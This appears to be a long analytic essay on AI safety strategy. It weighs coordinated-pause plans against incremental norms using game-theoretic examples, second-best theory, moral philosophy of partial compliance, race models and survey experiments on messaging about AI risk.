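| B | Adds such rules and tries to hold back Chinese AI, perhaps by sabotage | More than C, if the sabotage works |
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that both can verify | About ten years |
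| S, "shut it all down" | Halts development by agreement | No fixed end |

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who co-wrote the scenario, has a similar scale that sorts plans from A to E by lead time, meaning how long careful developers can work on safety before less careful ones overtake them. His Plan A assumes about ten years, Plan B one to three years, Plan C two to nine months, and Plans D and E almost none.

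These differences change which safety work makes sense. With a lead of ten years, researchers could abandon a type of AI that proved hard to align and start again with another. With six months, a company could add monitoring and test its model more thoroughly, but it would have to use roughly the model it had. With no lead, the only safeguards likely to stay in place are those that add so little expense or delay that a company in a hurry will not bother to remove them.

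In 2025 Joshua Clymer, also of Redwood Research, wrote a plan for a single responsible developer that cannot count on governments. The company would keep up with its rivals until AI began to speed up its own research significantly. Until then, it would put most of its safety effort into preparation, such as improving security, warning the outside world and getting ready to use AI systems as safety researchers. It would then try to hand safety research over to AI systems that people had good reason to trust, or help bring about a coordinated pause. If neither was possible, it would give up its place in the race. The plan assumes the company is near the front and willing to leave, but a company that has fought to reach the front will have investors and staff who want it to stay there.

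Karnofsky had made a more modest proposal in 2023, before he worked on Anthropic's policy. He preferred the word "playbook" to "plan". He argued that someone needs a plan when failure is nearly certain unless several unusual things all go right, but he thought the world had a fair chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety grew no further and made no surprising discoveries. He therefore looked for measures that did not depend on one another and would each help a little if they partly worked and a lot if they fully worked.

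He chose alignment research, standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and protection against the theft of models. He called the company the trickiest of these because it could do enormous harm, and he disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic. On standards, he imagined several leading companies adopting loose voluntary rules that governments would later copy and tighten. So far, this has only partly happened. By his reasoning, partial success is still useful, but people who think the chance of survival is close to zero without drastic action would see little value in it and would expect a playbook of partial measures only to delay failure.

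### What is worth doing at every level

The plans overlap more than the arguments for them suggest. Greenblatt says in Mowshowitz's collection that Plan A would still help if governments carried it out partly or badly, and that verification and openness alone would help a lot. Kokotajlo lists smaller steps that would be useful now, including chip tracking, whistleblower protection and more AI expertise in government. Scher and colleagues describe a staged route to their treaty. An incrementalist could support many of these measures without accepting the plans' final goals.

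The table sorts the main kinds of work by what they would achieve in a world that cooperates and in one that does not.

| Work | If governments agree to slow down | If political will stays low |
|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment and on controlling AI systems | Makes use of the extra years | Gives a hurried developer safeguards it can apply |
| Security against theft | Keeps secret projects from catching up | Could cost a thief months |
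| Openness and whistleblower protection | Helps countries to catch cheats | Lets outsiders find problems that a company has missed or hidden |
| Defences against pandemics and hacking | Reduce the harm from misuse | Do the same, even if superintelligence never comes |
| Devices that check how chips are used | Essential | Mostly wasted, unless one country uses them to enforce its own rules |
| Treaty terms and foreign sites for data centres | Essential | Wasted |

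Kokotajlo has suggested an early domestic rule that would require a company to use 80% of its computing power to serve customers and allow only 20% for research. This would slow the development of new models without shutting down existing products. Regulators could use the checking devices to enforce the rule, which they could not do if they had to take the company's word for how it used its chips.

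Work that is useful only under an international deal has at least a four-in-five chance of being wasted, by the authors' own odds. That is a good reason to put most people and money into other kinds of work. But the checking devices are the hardest part to improvise. In the scenario, a president seeks the deal in 2029, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and the equipment takes one or two years to get ready. If engineers wait for a president to ask for it, they may deliver it after the race is over.

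## What a norm achieves when only some follow it

Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty would have every developer slow down together. Until governments agree to something like them, each company has to decide whether to slow down alone. People who plan from better norms often think that somebody has to go first. Incrementalists reply that a rule can be harmful for one company to follow alone even if it would be right for everyone to follow together.

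### Two developers

Suppose only two companies can build dangerous AI, and one is more careful than the other. The less careful company never pauses unless the other does. The numbers here are invented. If both companies pause, the chance of catastrophe is 2%. If both proceed, it is 20%. If only the careful company pauses, it is 25%, because the less careful one is then more likely to build the most powerful system.

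With these numbers, one company's pause makes the world more dangerous unless the rival follows. If the pause leads the rival to pause too with probability *p*, the risk is:

2*p* + 25(1 − *p*) = 25 − 23*p* per cent

This is lower than 20% when *p* is more than 5/23, or about 22%. A careful company should therefore pause if it sees a one-in-three chance of its rival following, but carry on if it sees a one-in-ten chance. Two such companies could make opposite choices even if their managers agreed about everything else, including how dangerous the race is.

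The careful company could instead offer to pause if its rival does. Suppose the rival accepts with probability *q*, and both proceed if it refuses. The risk is then 20 − 18*q* per cent, so any chance of acceptance makes the offer better than proceeding without one. If the rival is equally likely to pause under either approach, the offer is also better than an unconditional pause, because it never leaves the less careful company proceeding alone. The two are equal only if the rival is certain to agree. The careful company should therefore prefer an unconditional pause only if it believes that going first makes its rival much more likely to stop. At *q* = 20%, for example, the offer's risk is 16.4%, and an unconditional pause is better only if *p* is more than about 37%, which is over 17 percentage points higher than *q*.

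Going first might have that effect, because a company that stops at its own expense shows that it believes its own warnings. But it gives up its main bargaining chip, and the rival can take its customers.

A short pause adds less risk if it fails. Suppose the careful company stops for a month and resumes if its rival has not followed, and that such a failed pause raises the risk only to 21%. Pausing is then better than proceeding if *p* is more than about 5%, and better than the conditional offer if *p* is more than about 24%. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 was similarly small.

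### Rules for a society that obeys them

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished ideal theory from non-ideal theory. Ideal theory describes the principles of a just society whose members follow them. Non-ideal theory covers what to do about injustice and about people who break the rules. Rawls thought ideal theory should come first, because without it reformers have nothing to aim for.

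Rawls's ideal society is very unlike the AI industry. Wiens (2015) points out in *Assessing Ideal Theories* that Rawls assumed citizens have a sense of justice that stops them from taking advantage of one another, and that their society has no dealings with other societies. A frontier developer has foreign rivals and cannot count on their restraint. Rawls's method of starting with the ideal supports describing better norms before anyone follows them, but it doesn't imply that one company should act as if everyone already did.

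Following only part of an ideal can go wrong. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed, in their theorem of the second best, that if one condition of the best possible outcome cannot be met, meeting the remaining conditions is generally no longer the best thing to do.

Their proof starts with a planner who chooses quantities of *n* goods to make a society's welfare, F, as high as possible within a limit on production, G. Let Fᵢ be the welfare that a little more of good *i* would add, and Gᵢ what it would cost in production. At the best allocation, the following holds for every good *i* when the planner compares it with a reference good *n*:

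Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

In words, how much people value one good relative to another matches how much it costs relative to the other. Now suppose a monopoly keeps the first good too expensive, so that F₁/Fₙ equals G₁/Gₙ multiplied by some number other than 1. When Lipsey and Lancaster solved the problem again with this constraint, the condition for every other good gained an extra factor, which depends on how that good interacts with the first and nth goods. This factor is usually not 1, so the planner should usually depart from the original conditions for the other goods too.

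Lipsey's *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007) retells a more familiar example, about tariffs, from the original paper. Suppose a small country bakes its own bread and imports cheese and wine. With no other distortions, it would do best with no tariffs. But if the government cannot remove its tariff on wine, removing the one on cheese may not be best. If people mostly eat cheese with wine, the government should subsidise cheese, because people will then buy more of the wine that the tariff discourages. If they mostly eat cheese with bread, it should tax cheese even more heavily than wine, because the wine tariff has already led them to buy too much bread.

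The theorem applies when people fail to meet one of the ideal principles, whatever the reason. Philosophers have often used it to argue that Rawls's principles do not apply to real societies, because his assumptions about them are false. Wiens shows that this misreads the theorem, since false assumptions do not guarantee that people will fail to meet a principle. People can therefore still aim for an ideal that they have a good chance of reaching in full. If they will fall short, they cannot assume that getting closer is an improvement.

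This warning applies to both approaches to AI norms. A company that adopts its own part of Plan A may do harm if nobody else adopts theirs. An incrementalist also cannot assume that every small step meant to make the industry safer will do so. Lipsey advises looking for improvements in particular situations and assessing each one using theory, evidence and a good deal of judgement. This advice favours the incremental method but does not automatically justify any step.

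Wiens (2019) shows in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that the mathematics also covers choices between values such as freedom and equality. But the theorem doesn't imply that an ideal is a bad guide. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether Lipsey and Lancaster proved that people should not try to get as close to an ideal as they can. Their conditions concern ratios, and an outcome can miss every ratio slightly and still be close to the ideal.

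The theorem also does not apply where the parts of a problem do not affect each other. Lipsey accepts this, although he knows of few such cases in real economies. AI safeguards vary a lot in how much their value depends on what other developers do. A developer that stops its own agents from breaking into other companies prevents that harm whatever its rivals do. Filters that block help with biological weapons achieve less if a rival sells an equally capable model without them. The value of a pause depends most on what other companies do. A careful developer can therefore adopt some of the norms of a better-prepared society at once, even if it has good reason to wait before adopting others.

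### What careful companies owe

A company might also feel that it is unfair to be asked to do more because its rivals do too little. The philosopher Liam Murphy defends a version of this complaint in *The demands of beneficence* (1993), arguing that a duty to do good should not become more demanding as fewer people are expected to comply with it. Each person, he thinks, should do as much good as possible but need not sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. His later book, *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argues that the trouble with utilitarianism is that it makes unfair demands on those who comply.

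The usual test case comes from Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and any one of the ten adults standing beside it could save them all. If nine adults walk away, Murphy's principle requires the last one to save only one child. Most people think she should save them all, as she should if a fallen tree had blocked the other nine. Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* considers recalculating the shares whenever an adult leaves, so that five remaining adults would have to save two children each. Murphy would reject this, but he then has to say when the shares become fixed, and any moment he picks seems arbitrary if the adults arrive at the pond one by one.

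Murphy's argument gives a careful developer some defence for refusing to pay for all the safety research that its rivals neglect, but a much weaker one for building a dangerous model. Murphy is limiting duties to help, which a group of people can share. Kugelberg and Stemplowska contrast these with the duty not to harm, which each person has separately. A driver may not speed through a village just because other drivers do. If training a dangerous model is more like speeding than like failing to rescue someone, a developer's duty not to train one stays the same however its rivals behave.

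In the two-developer example, the careful company stops endangering people itself when it pauses, but if its rival carries on, the total danger rises from 20% to 25%. Two people who agree on every number could still give the company different advice. Someone who thinks the duty not to harm is nearly absolute will tell it to pause whatever *p* is, while someone who cares only about the outcome will tell it to pause if *p* is high enough.

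### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have also asked how far people should plan around their own failings. Holly Smith introduced the standard case in 1978. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes it, a student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and comments, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, the student asks someone less helpful and gets a second-rate job. If she agrees but never comments, the student gets no job. The professor could comment, but if she agrees, she won't.

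Possibilists say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do. Actualists say she should decline, because declining would lead to a better result than agreeing. Critics of possibilism object that it can require people to take the first step towards the worst outcome. Under possibilism, she should agree even if the student would kill himself after getting no job. Possibilists can reply that she has an unconditional duty to agree and help, and a second duty to decline if she isn't going to help. Critics of actualism object that it excuses her too easily, since she doesn't have to agree if she is unreliable.

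In 1986 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended actualism with a version of the Professor Procrastinate case in which he is asked to review a book. Chung (2019) retells it in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*. Jackson and Pargetter accepted that Procrastinate should say no, and also that he should say yes and then write the review. This looks contradictory, since he cannot do both. They answered, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he should say no only because he would not write the review. If he did say yes and write it, that reason would no longer hold, and he would have done everything he should.

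A developer deciding whether to promise to pause faces the same choice as Procrastinate. The best outcome is to promise and keep the promise, and the worst may be to promise, let others rely on it and then keep developing. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, it did much what an actualist would advise a company to do if it doubted it would keep its word. A possibilist would answer that Anthropic could have kept the promise and should have.

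The debate gives less support to a company that pauses alone in the hope that others will follow. Possibilists count only what the agent herself can do, and whether a rival pauses is up to the rival. So even for a possibilist, the fact that the rival could pause is no reason to ignore the chance that it won't. A possibilist who treats the two companies as a single agent can say that they should pause together, but that doesn't settle what either should do if the other refuses.

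Jackson and Pargetter, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), also thought that evaluating options is separate from choosing which options to compare. Campaigners who ask only whether a company should pause or proceed can miss a better option. If *p* is 30% and *q* is 20%, for example, pausing is better than proceeding but worse than the conditional offer.

### Whether a careful company makes the race safer

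The example assumes that the careful company's presence lowers the risk by five percentage points, compared with the less careful company proceeding alone. The table changes that assumption and keeps the other invented numbers the same.

| Risk if only the careful company pauses | Pausing beats proceeding if *p* is above | Pausing beats the offer (*q* = 20%) if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | any value will do | 10% |
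| 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 22% | 37% |
| 30% | 36% | 49% |

If the careful company's presence makes the race more dangerous, as in the first row, the company should pause even if nobody follows. It needs much better odds that others will follow if its presence prevents a lot of harm, as in the last row. Supporters of staying at the frontier usually expect the careful company to win, to invent safeguards that others copy or to persuade governments to act. Their critics think it mostly adds another competitor for its rivals to try to beat.

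Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of a race to build powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The other teams' precautions have no direct effect on that risk.

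The teams' "enmity" also varies between versions of the model. At an enmity of 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses its safety level knowing that the others are making the same calculation, until none can gain by changing its choice. If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, they all choose a safety level equal to μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1.

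The table applies the formulas in the paper to a race with μ = 1, in which skill and cutting corners matter about equally.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill is known, enmity 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody's skill is known, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Everyone's skill is known, enmity 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's skill is known, enmity 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

The danger here increases with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also increases when teams know one another's skill, because a team that can see a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. When every team knows the others' skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Anthropic's policy of delaying when it has a clear lead follows similar reasoning.

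Adding competitors can make the race safer. If each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than cutting corners, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it faces many others. At μ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

In the model, a team becomes perfectly safe if its only rival leaves the race, whereas in the invented example the risk is 25%. The results differ because every team in the model understands the danger and cuts corners only to win, so a team without a rival has no reason to cut them. The less careful company in the example is dangerous even when it is alone, perhaps because its managers don't believe the warnings. A careful company that is thinking of leaving therefore needs to know why its rivals are careless. Its departure could help if they are afraid of losing,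 but it would leave the race to them if they think the danger is exaggerated.

The model cannot show which is true of real companies, and statements by their leaders in 2026 support both possibilities. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, while Mark Zuckerberg doubted that it needed to. Armstrong and colleagues also let each team choose its safety level only once, so no team can pause to see what a rival does.

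### Whether rivals follow

The other disputed number is *p*. The closest historical parallel is nuclear testing, where one of two rivals stopped on its own several times. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop. The United States and Britain finished their own tests that year and then stopped too, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests again. He extended the halt several times, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in early 1987. He announced another halt in October 1991, and a year later the US Congress passed a law suspending American tests.

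The Soviet Union made much the same gesture each time but got different results. By 1991 the Cold War was ending, and many members of Congress already wanted to stop. The gesture probably helped people in Washington who agreed with it more than it persuaded those who didn't. An AI company considering a pause should therefore ask whether anyone at its rivals, or in a position to regulate them, is already arguing for one.

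Treaties that began without the main powers have a mixed record. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines took effect without the United States, Russia, China or India. It still influenced some countries outside it. In 2014 the United States promised to stop using such mines except on the Korean peninsula, though Donald Trump dropped that policy in 2020 and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. Then Russia's war in Ukraine put the treaty under strain. The United States sent Ukraine mines in 2024, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty because Russia, which had kept its mines, had become more threatening.

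The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, also agreed in 1997, did less to change the behaviour of countries outside it. The United States never ratified it, and it set no binding limits for China or India. The countries with targets met them as a group, partly because industry in the former communist countries had collapsed. But by 2012 the world was emitting over 50% more carbon dioxide than in 1990. Limits in one country can also push factories to another, much as the customers of an AI company that pauses can move to its rivals.

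Efforts to protect the ozone layer did much better, but mainly after countries moved from acting separately to acting under a treaty. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damage the layer. The European Community responded only by capping its capacity to produce the main CFCs and cutting their use in aerosols by about 30%. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 brought the big producers together and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 1990 its members added a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China and India joined within two years, and eventually every member of the United Nations did. Companies were also developing substitutes they could sell, whereas a company that pauses AI development has no substitute to sell.

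Montreal worked more like a conditional offer than a lone example, because joining brought benefits that countries lost by refusing. This suggests that *q* may depend on what comes with the offer. A developer that offered to share its safety methods with any company that paused, or asked its government to sell advanced chips only to companies that paused, would probably do better than one that only asked others to pause. We cannot estimate either probability from these few famous cases. They involve governments, and nobody can force a country to follow another the way a national legislature can force a company.

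A rival may also only pretend to follow the norm. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. Both countries signed a treaty banning them in 1972, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. If the less careful company in the example did the same, everyone would believe the risk was 2% when it was 25%, and the careful company would have no reason to resume.

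## Whether demanding more makes more politically possible

What people have already asked for may affect how likely a rival is to follow a pause and how strict a law voters will accept. Incrementalists mostly treat political will as given and ask for what they can get now. People who plan from better norms often think that demands create political will, because listeners compare each proposal with the others they have heard. If someone calls for a ban on superintelligence and politicians take the call seriously, compulsory audits may start to look moderate. But a demand that sounds absurd could make people distrust the milder ones that follow it.

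### Speaking without embarrassment

Nate Soares argues for bold speech in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He says people are good at reading social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of thinking that AI could kill everyone teaches listeners to find the idea shameful. He recalls a dinner where he urged the other guests to be frank with an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might one day help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry and could start in as little as three years.

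Soares's main political example is SB 1047, the California AI safety bill. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to demand strict rules. By the time the legislature passed it, the bill required little more than annual safety reports, and the governor vetoed it anyway. One of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares drew the opposite lesson. Politicians such as JD Vance were attacking AI regulation as a gift to the big technology companies, which he took as a sign that they had not understood that the danger was extinction. He thinks the modest request made the warning hard to believe, since people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He admits that the episode is consistent with both interpretations.

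Soares has somewhat better evidence from the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who liked the book would say so only in private. Endorsing a book is also much easier than voting for a strict law. Soares saw a real chance that politicians and journalists would take the risk of extinction seriously by the end of 2025, but that December Trump was trying to stop the states from regulating AI at all.

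In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Holly Elmore, who organised the campaign group PauseAI US, says she thinks people underestimate how far opinion can move because they forget how far it has already moved. She remembers that almost none of the older people around her supported gay marriage in 2000, though many now believe they always did. She suggests that people remember being kinder or more progressive than average but forget their actual opinions, so they assume their past views were kind or progressive by today's standards.

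She thinks people forget in the same way about AI. When she began organising, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was almost impossible politically and that extinction was too strange a subject for a mass movement. About three years later, the former presidential candidate Mitt Romney called extinction risk from AI the nation's "highest and most urgent" priority. By her account, the White House had also just used export controls to cut off access to one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

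Her examples show that confident predictions about what the public will never accept can be badly wrong, but they are weaker evidence that campaigners caused the change. An administration can drop an export control as easily as Trump dropped Biden's executive order, and her claim that Americans rank AI danger above guns and abortion is true of one pollster's list but not of Pew's. Her example of gay marriage is also a campaign that won. The campaign against alcohol moved its demand from the fringe into the US constitution, but voters repealed it within 14 years.

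### How a demand can backfire

Seth Herd, who has done academic research on cognitive biases, warned in *AI scares and changing public beliefs* that forceful argument might make people more sceptical of AI risk, as he thinks it did with climate change. As the evidence for man-made warming grew and experts came to agree on it, about half the American public became more sceptical. Herd's explanation is that friends reward people for sharing the group's beliefs, which makes arguments for those beliefs easier to think of. He advises campaigners to show respect, give people time and avoid overstating their certainty. He thinks someone who hears that doom is 99% likely will decide the speaker is crazy before hearing the assumptions behind the number.

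The climate case does not show that campaigners' tone caused the split in public opinion. The split followed party lines, so voters may have been copying their party's leaders. Herd himself calls the reasons unclear, and he had some hope for AI because opinion on it had not yet split by party.

Democrats and Republicans still hardly differ on extinction risk, as Politico's September 2026 poll showed. They differ more on jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing work to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but the results don't support the idea that a campaign can more easily avoid a partisan fight by focusing on everyday harms.

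A second danger, which some people feared in 2023, is that campaigners will lose credibility if the catastrophe is slow to arrive. Others reply that AI will keep advancing in surprising ways in the meantime, so few people will conclude that there was nothing to worry about. Gallup's figures fit a mixture of the two, since the share of people who think AI does more harm than good fell between 2023 and 2025 and then recovered.

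Campaigners can reduce this danger by not naming dates, and may lose little by doing so. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment from March 2024 by Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang. They told randomly chosen groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. The group given the 2026 date was not significantly more alarmed than the others. But the experiment was about jobs, and a date for extinction might frighten people more.

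Some campaigners want to go beyond frank speech and make it shameful to build superintelligence, as earlier movements did with slavery and landmines. They argue that police and officials will enforce a ban only if they believe it is right. Critics answer that stigma works late in a campaign, when most people already agree. They say that if a small movement calls respected scientists evil, onlookers have to pick a side and may well pick the scientists.

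### What a radical wing does for moderates

If the Overton-window argument is right, people who demand a lot should make their moderate allies more popular. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Each person read about one group in a movement and then about a second, moderate group, whose description never changed. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately. In the animal rights experiment, the group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to eating animals. In the climate experiment, it wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. In both experiments, the group either held peaceful marches or used tactics such as blocking traffic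 and damaging property.

The table shows the average support for the moderate group. The two experiments used different scales.

| The other group's demands and tactics | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demands, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

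Radical tactics raised support for the moderates in both experiments, but the effect was small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person who had not about 54% of the time. Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

The second row is the closest match to a group that peacefully demands a ban on superintelligence. The moderates did slightly better there than in the first row, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. So the experiments give little evidence that extreme demands either help moderates or hurt them. The demands did reduce support for the group that made them, from 4.46 to 2.53 in the animal rights experiment. The results don't justify radical tactics either, since the group that used them lost about four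 times as much support as the moderates gained.

*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, confirmed only half of this pattern. They showed participants a fake newspaper article about protesters who were all peaceful, all violent or a mix of the two. Among 485 people who read about protests over a British university's catering, a radical wing raised support for the moderates. Among 455 who read about American protests against fracking, a radical wing lowered support for the radicals and did not raise support for the moderates.

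Simpson and colleagues warn that their design encourages participants to contrast the groups, because it presents one straight after the other. In real politics, opponents try to make the groups look alike. Critics of AI regulation have done this by quoting Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes on data centres in articles that also attack much milder proposals.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll that made 1,007 likely voters choose between policies. When the options were mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful AI, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban. When the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and forced choices don't measure how much people care. Still, a politician who supports standards probably doesn't need to fear that voters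 will find a ban unthinkable.

These results suggest that advocates could divide the work. An organisation that needs officials' trust can ask for audits while others ask for a ban, without either doing the other much harm. Soares would object that people who privately want a ban will sound insincere when they ask for audits. Such people could state their fears in full and still ask for a small first step, but no experiment seems to have tested whether this sounds honest or strange. A fairly easy test would be to give people the same bill with either a frank or a mild explanation of its purpose.

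### Tipping a convention

Bold speakers may also hope to change what everyone else finds normal to say. The 25% figure for a critical mass comes from the main experiment on how a minority does this. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. They earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to always use a different name.

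In the five groups where this minority made up less than 25%, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others adopted the new name, and in one group all of them did. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, one extra person in the minority made the difference between failure and success.

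Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to hold everywhere, and in their theoretical model it changes with the length of people's memories. The experiment is a poor guide to whether companies will pause, because a company would give up far more by pausing than participants did by switching names. It is a better guide to what people will say, since whether someone can mention extinction at a dinner in Washington without embarrassment depends largely on whether others do.

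Even for speech, the result is hard to apply. A campaign with 10% support and one with 24% would look almost equally unsuccessful, so campaigners cannot tell from their failures how close they are to the tipping point. Any movement that is making no progress can claim to be just below it. The researchers' helpers also never wavered, whereas real speakers tire, change jobs or run for office.

### Experiments with messages about AI

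Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested a blunt message on a live audience. Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026, then answered objections and questions for about 45 minutes. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The average rose most, by 12 points, among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

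This is weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, there was no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. Nobody asked the audience again a month later. The difference between newcomers and experts does match Herd's own conversations, in which he found laypeople easy to convince and specialists very hard. He thinks the specialists matter more because the public follows their views.

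A much larger experiment found that changing people's opinions does not always make them more willing to act. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and randomly assigned some to read an invented politician's statement about automation and AI, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the balanced one raised it by 4 points. But the balanced statement, like the optimistic one, reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Roughly 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% did.

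These results do not support Herd's fear of polarisation. Pessimistic statements had more effect on people who started out positive about the technology, and optimistic ones on people who started out negative, so the two sides moved closer together. Battiston and colleagues think this may explain why parties ignore AI, since parties look for issues that divide voters. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and the statements were about jobs and growth and, unlike a real politician's, had no party label.

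Emotional tone also affects support for AI policy. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a frightening message about AI catastrophe raised people's sense of the risk most, but a hopeful one increased support for regulation more because it also persuaded them that rules could work. The frightening message had its clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. A campaign for a pause might therefore need a different tone from a campaign for audits.

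In late July 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions on dials. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei convinced liberals fairly well but left conservatives unmoved. After the Hugging Face break-in, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of that incident for its August sessions. Catastrophe then seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals, and many participants were horrified.

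The firm gives no sample size and also changed other parts of the script, so the break-in may not account for the whole effect. But most participants had never heard of the break-in before, which may help explain why it left national polls almost unchanged. People cannot take warning from an event they don't know about, so campaigners may do more good by describing the break-in than by making a stronger claim about the future.

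### Jobs, children and the risk of catastrophe

Many campaigners would rather not talk about extinction at all. Trippenbach and his co-authors, who work for campaign and policy organisations, advise them to start with harms that people already feel. They draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In it, 60% worried about what AI would do to relationships and 57% about jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. People still ranked AI itself below war, climate change and unemployment.

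In October 2025 they also tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups.

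The method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. It also records what people say would move them, which the petition experiment shows is a poor guide to what they do. Some of the evidence counts against the advice. Messages about mental health, one of the recommended subjects, did badly, though mostly because of one odd message about an AI therapist. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely thought of politics as the answer and instead saw retraining as their own responsibility.

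Even if the campaign succeeds, it may produce rules that do nothing about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope concern will spread from one AI issue to others, as separate worries about air, wildlife and energy joined into a single environmental cause. They concede that this spread could stall at measures such as parental controls. How far support carries over to preventing catastrophe depends on which rule the campaign produces.

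| Rule that a campaign on everyday harms might win | What it would do about AI risk |
|---|---|
| Age limits and parental controls for chatbots | Nothing |
| Retraining, or a tax on robots | Very little |
| Local limits on data centres | Slow AI down, if companies cannot build elsewhere |
| Safety tests before release | Reduce misuse, but miss dangers inside the company |
| Liability for harm | Make companies more careful, though nobody could collect after an extinction |
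| Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Help a good deal, if they cover models that only the company's staff use |

The 2026 elections partly tested this approach, and they produced local limits on data centres but no binding rule for frontier developers. Public anger about a local harm seems to lead only to local measures unless someone has already prepared a broader proposal.

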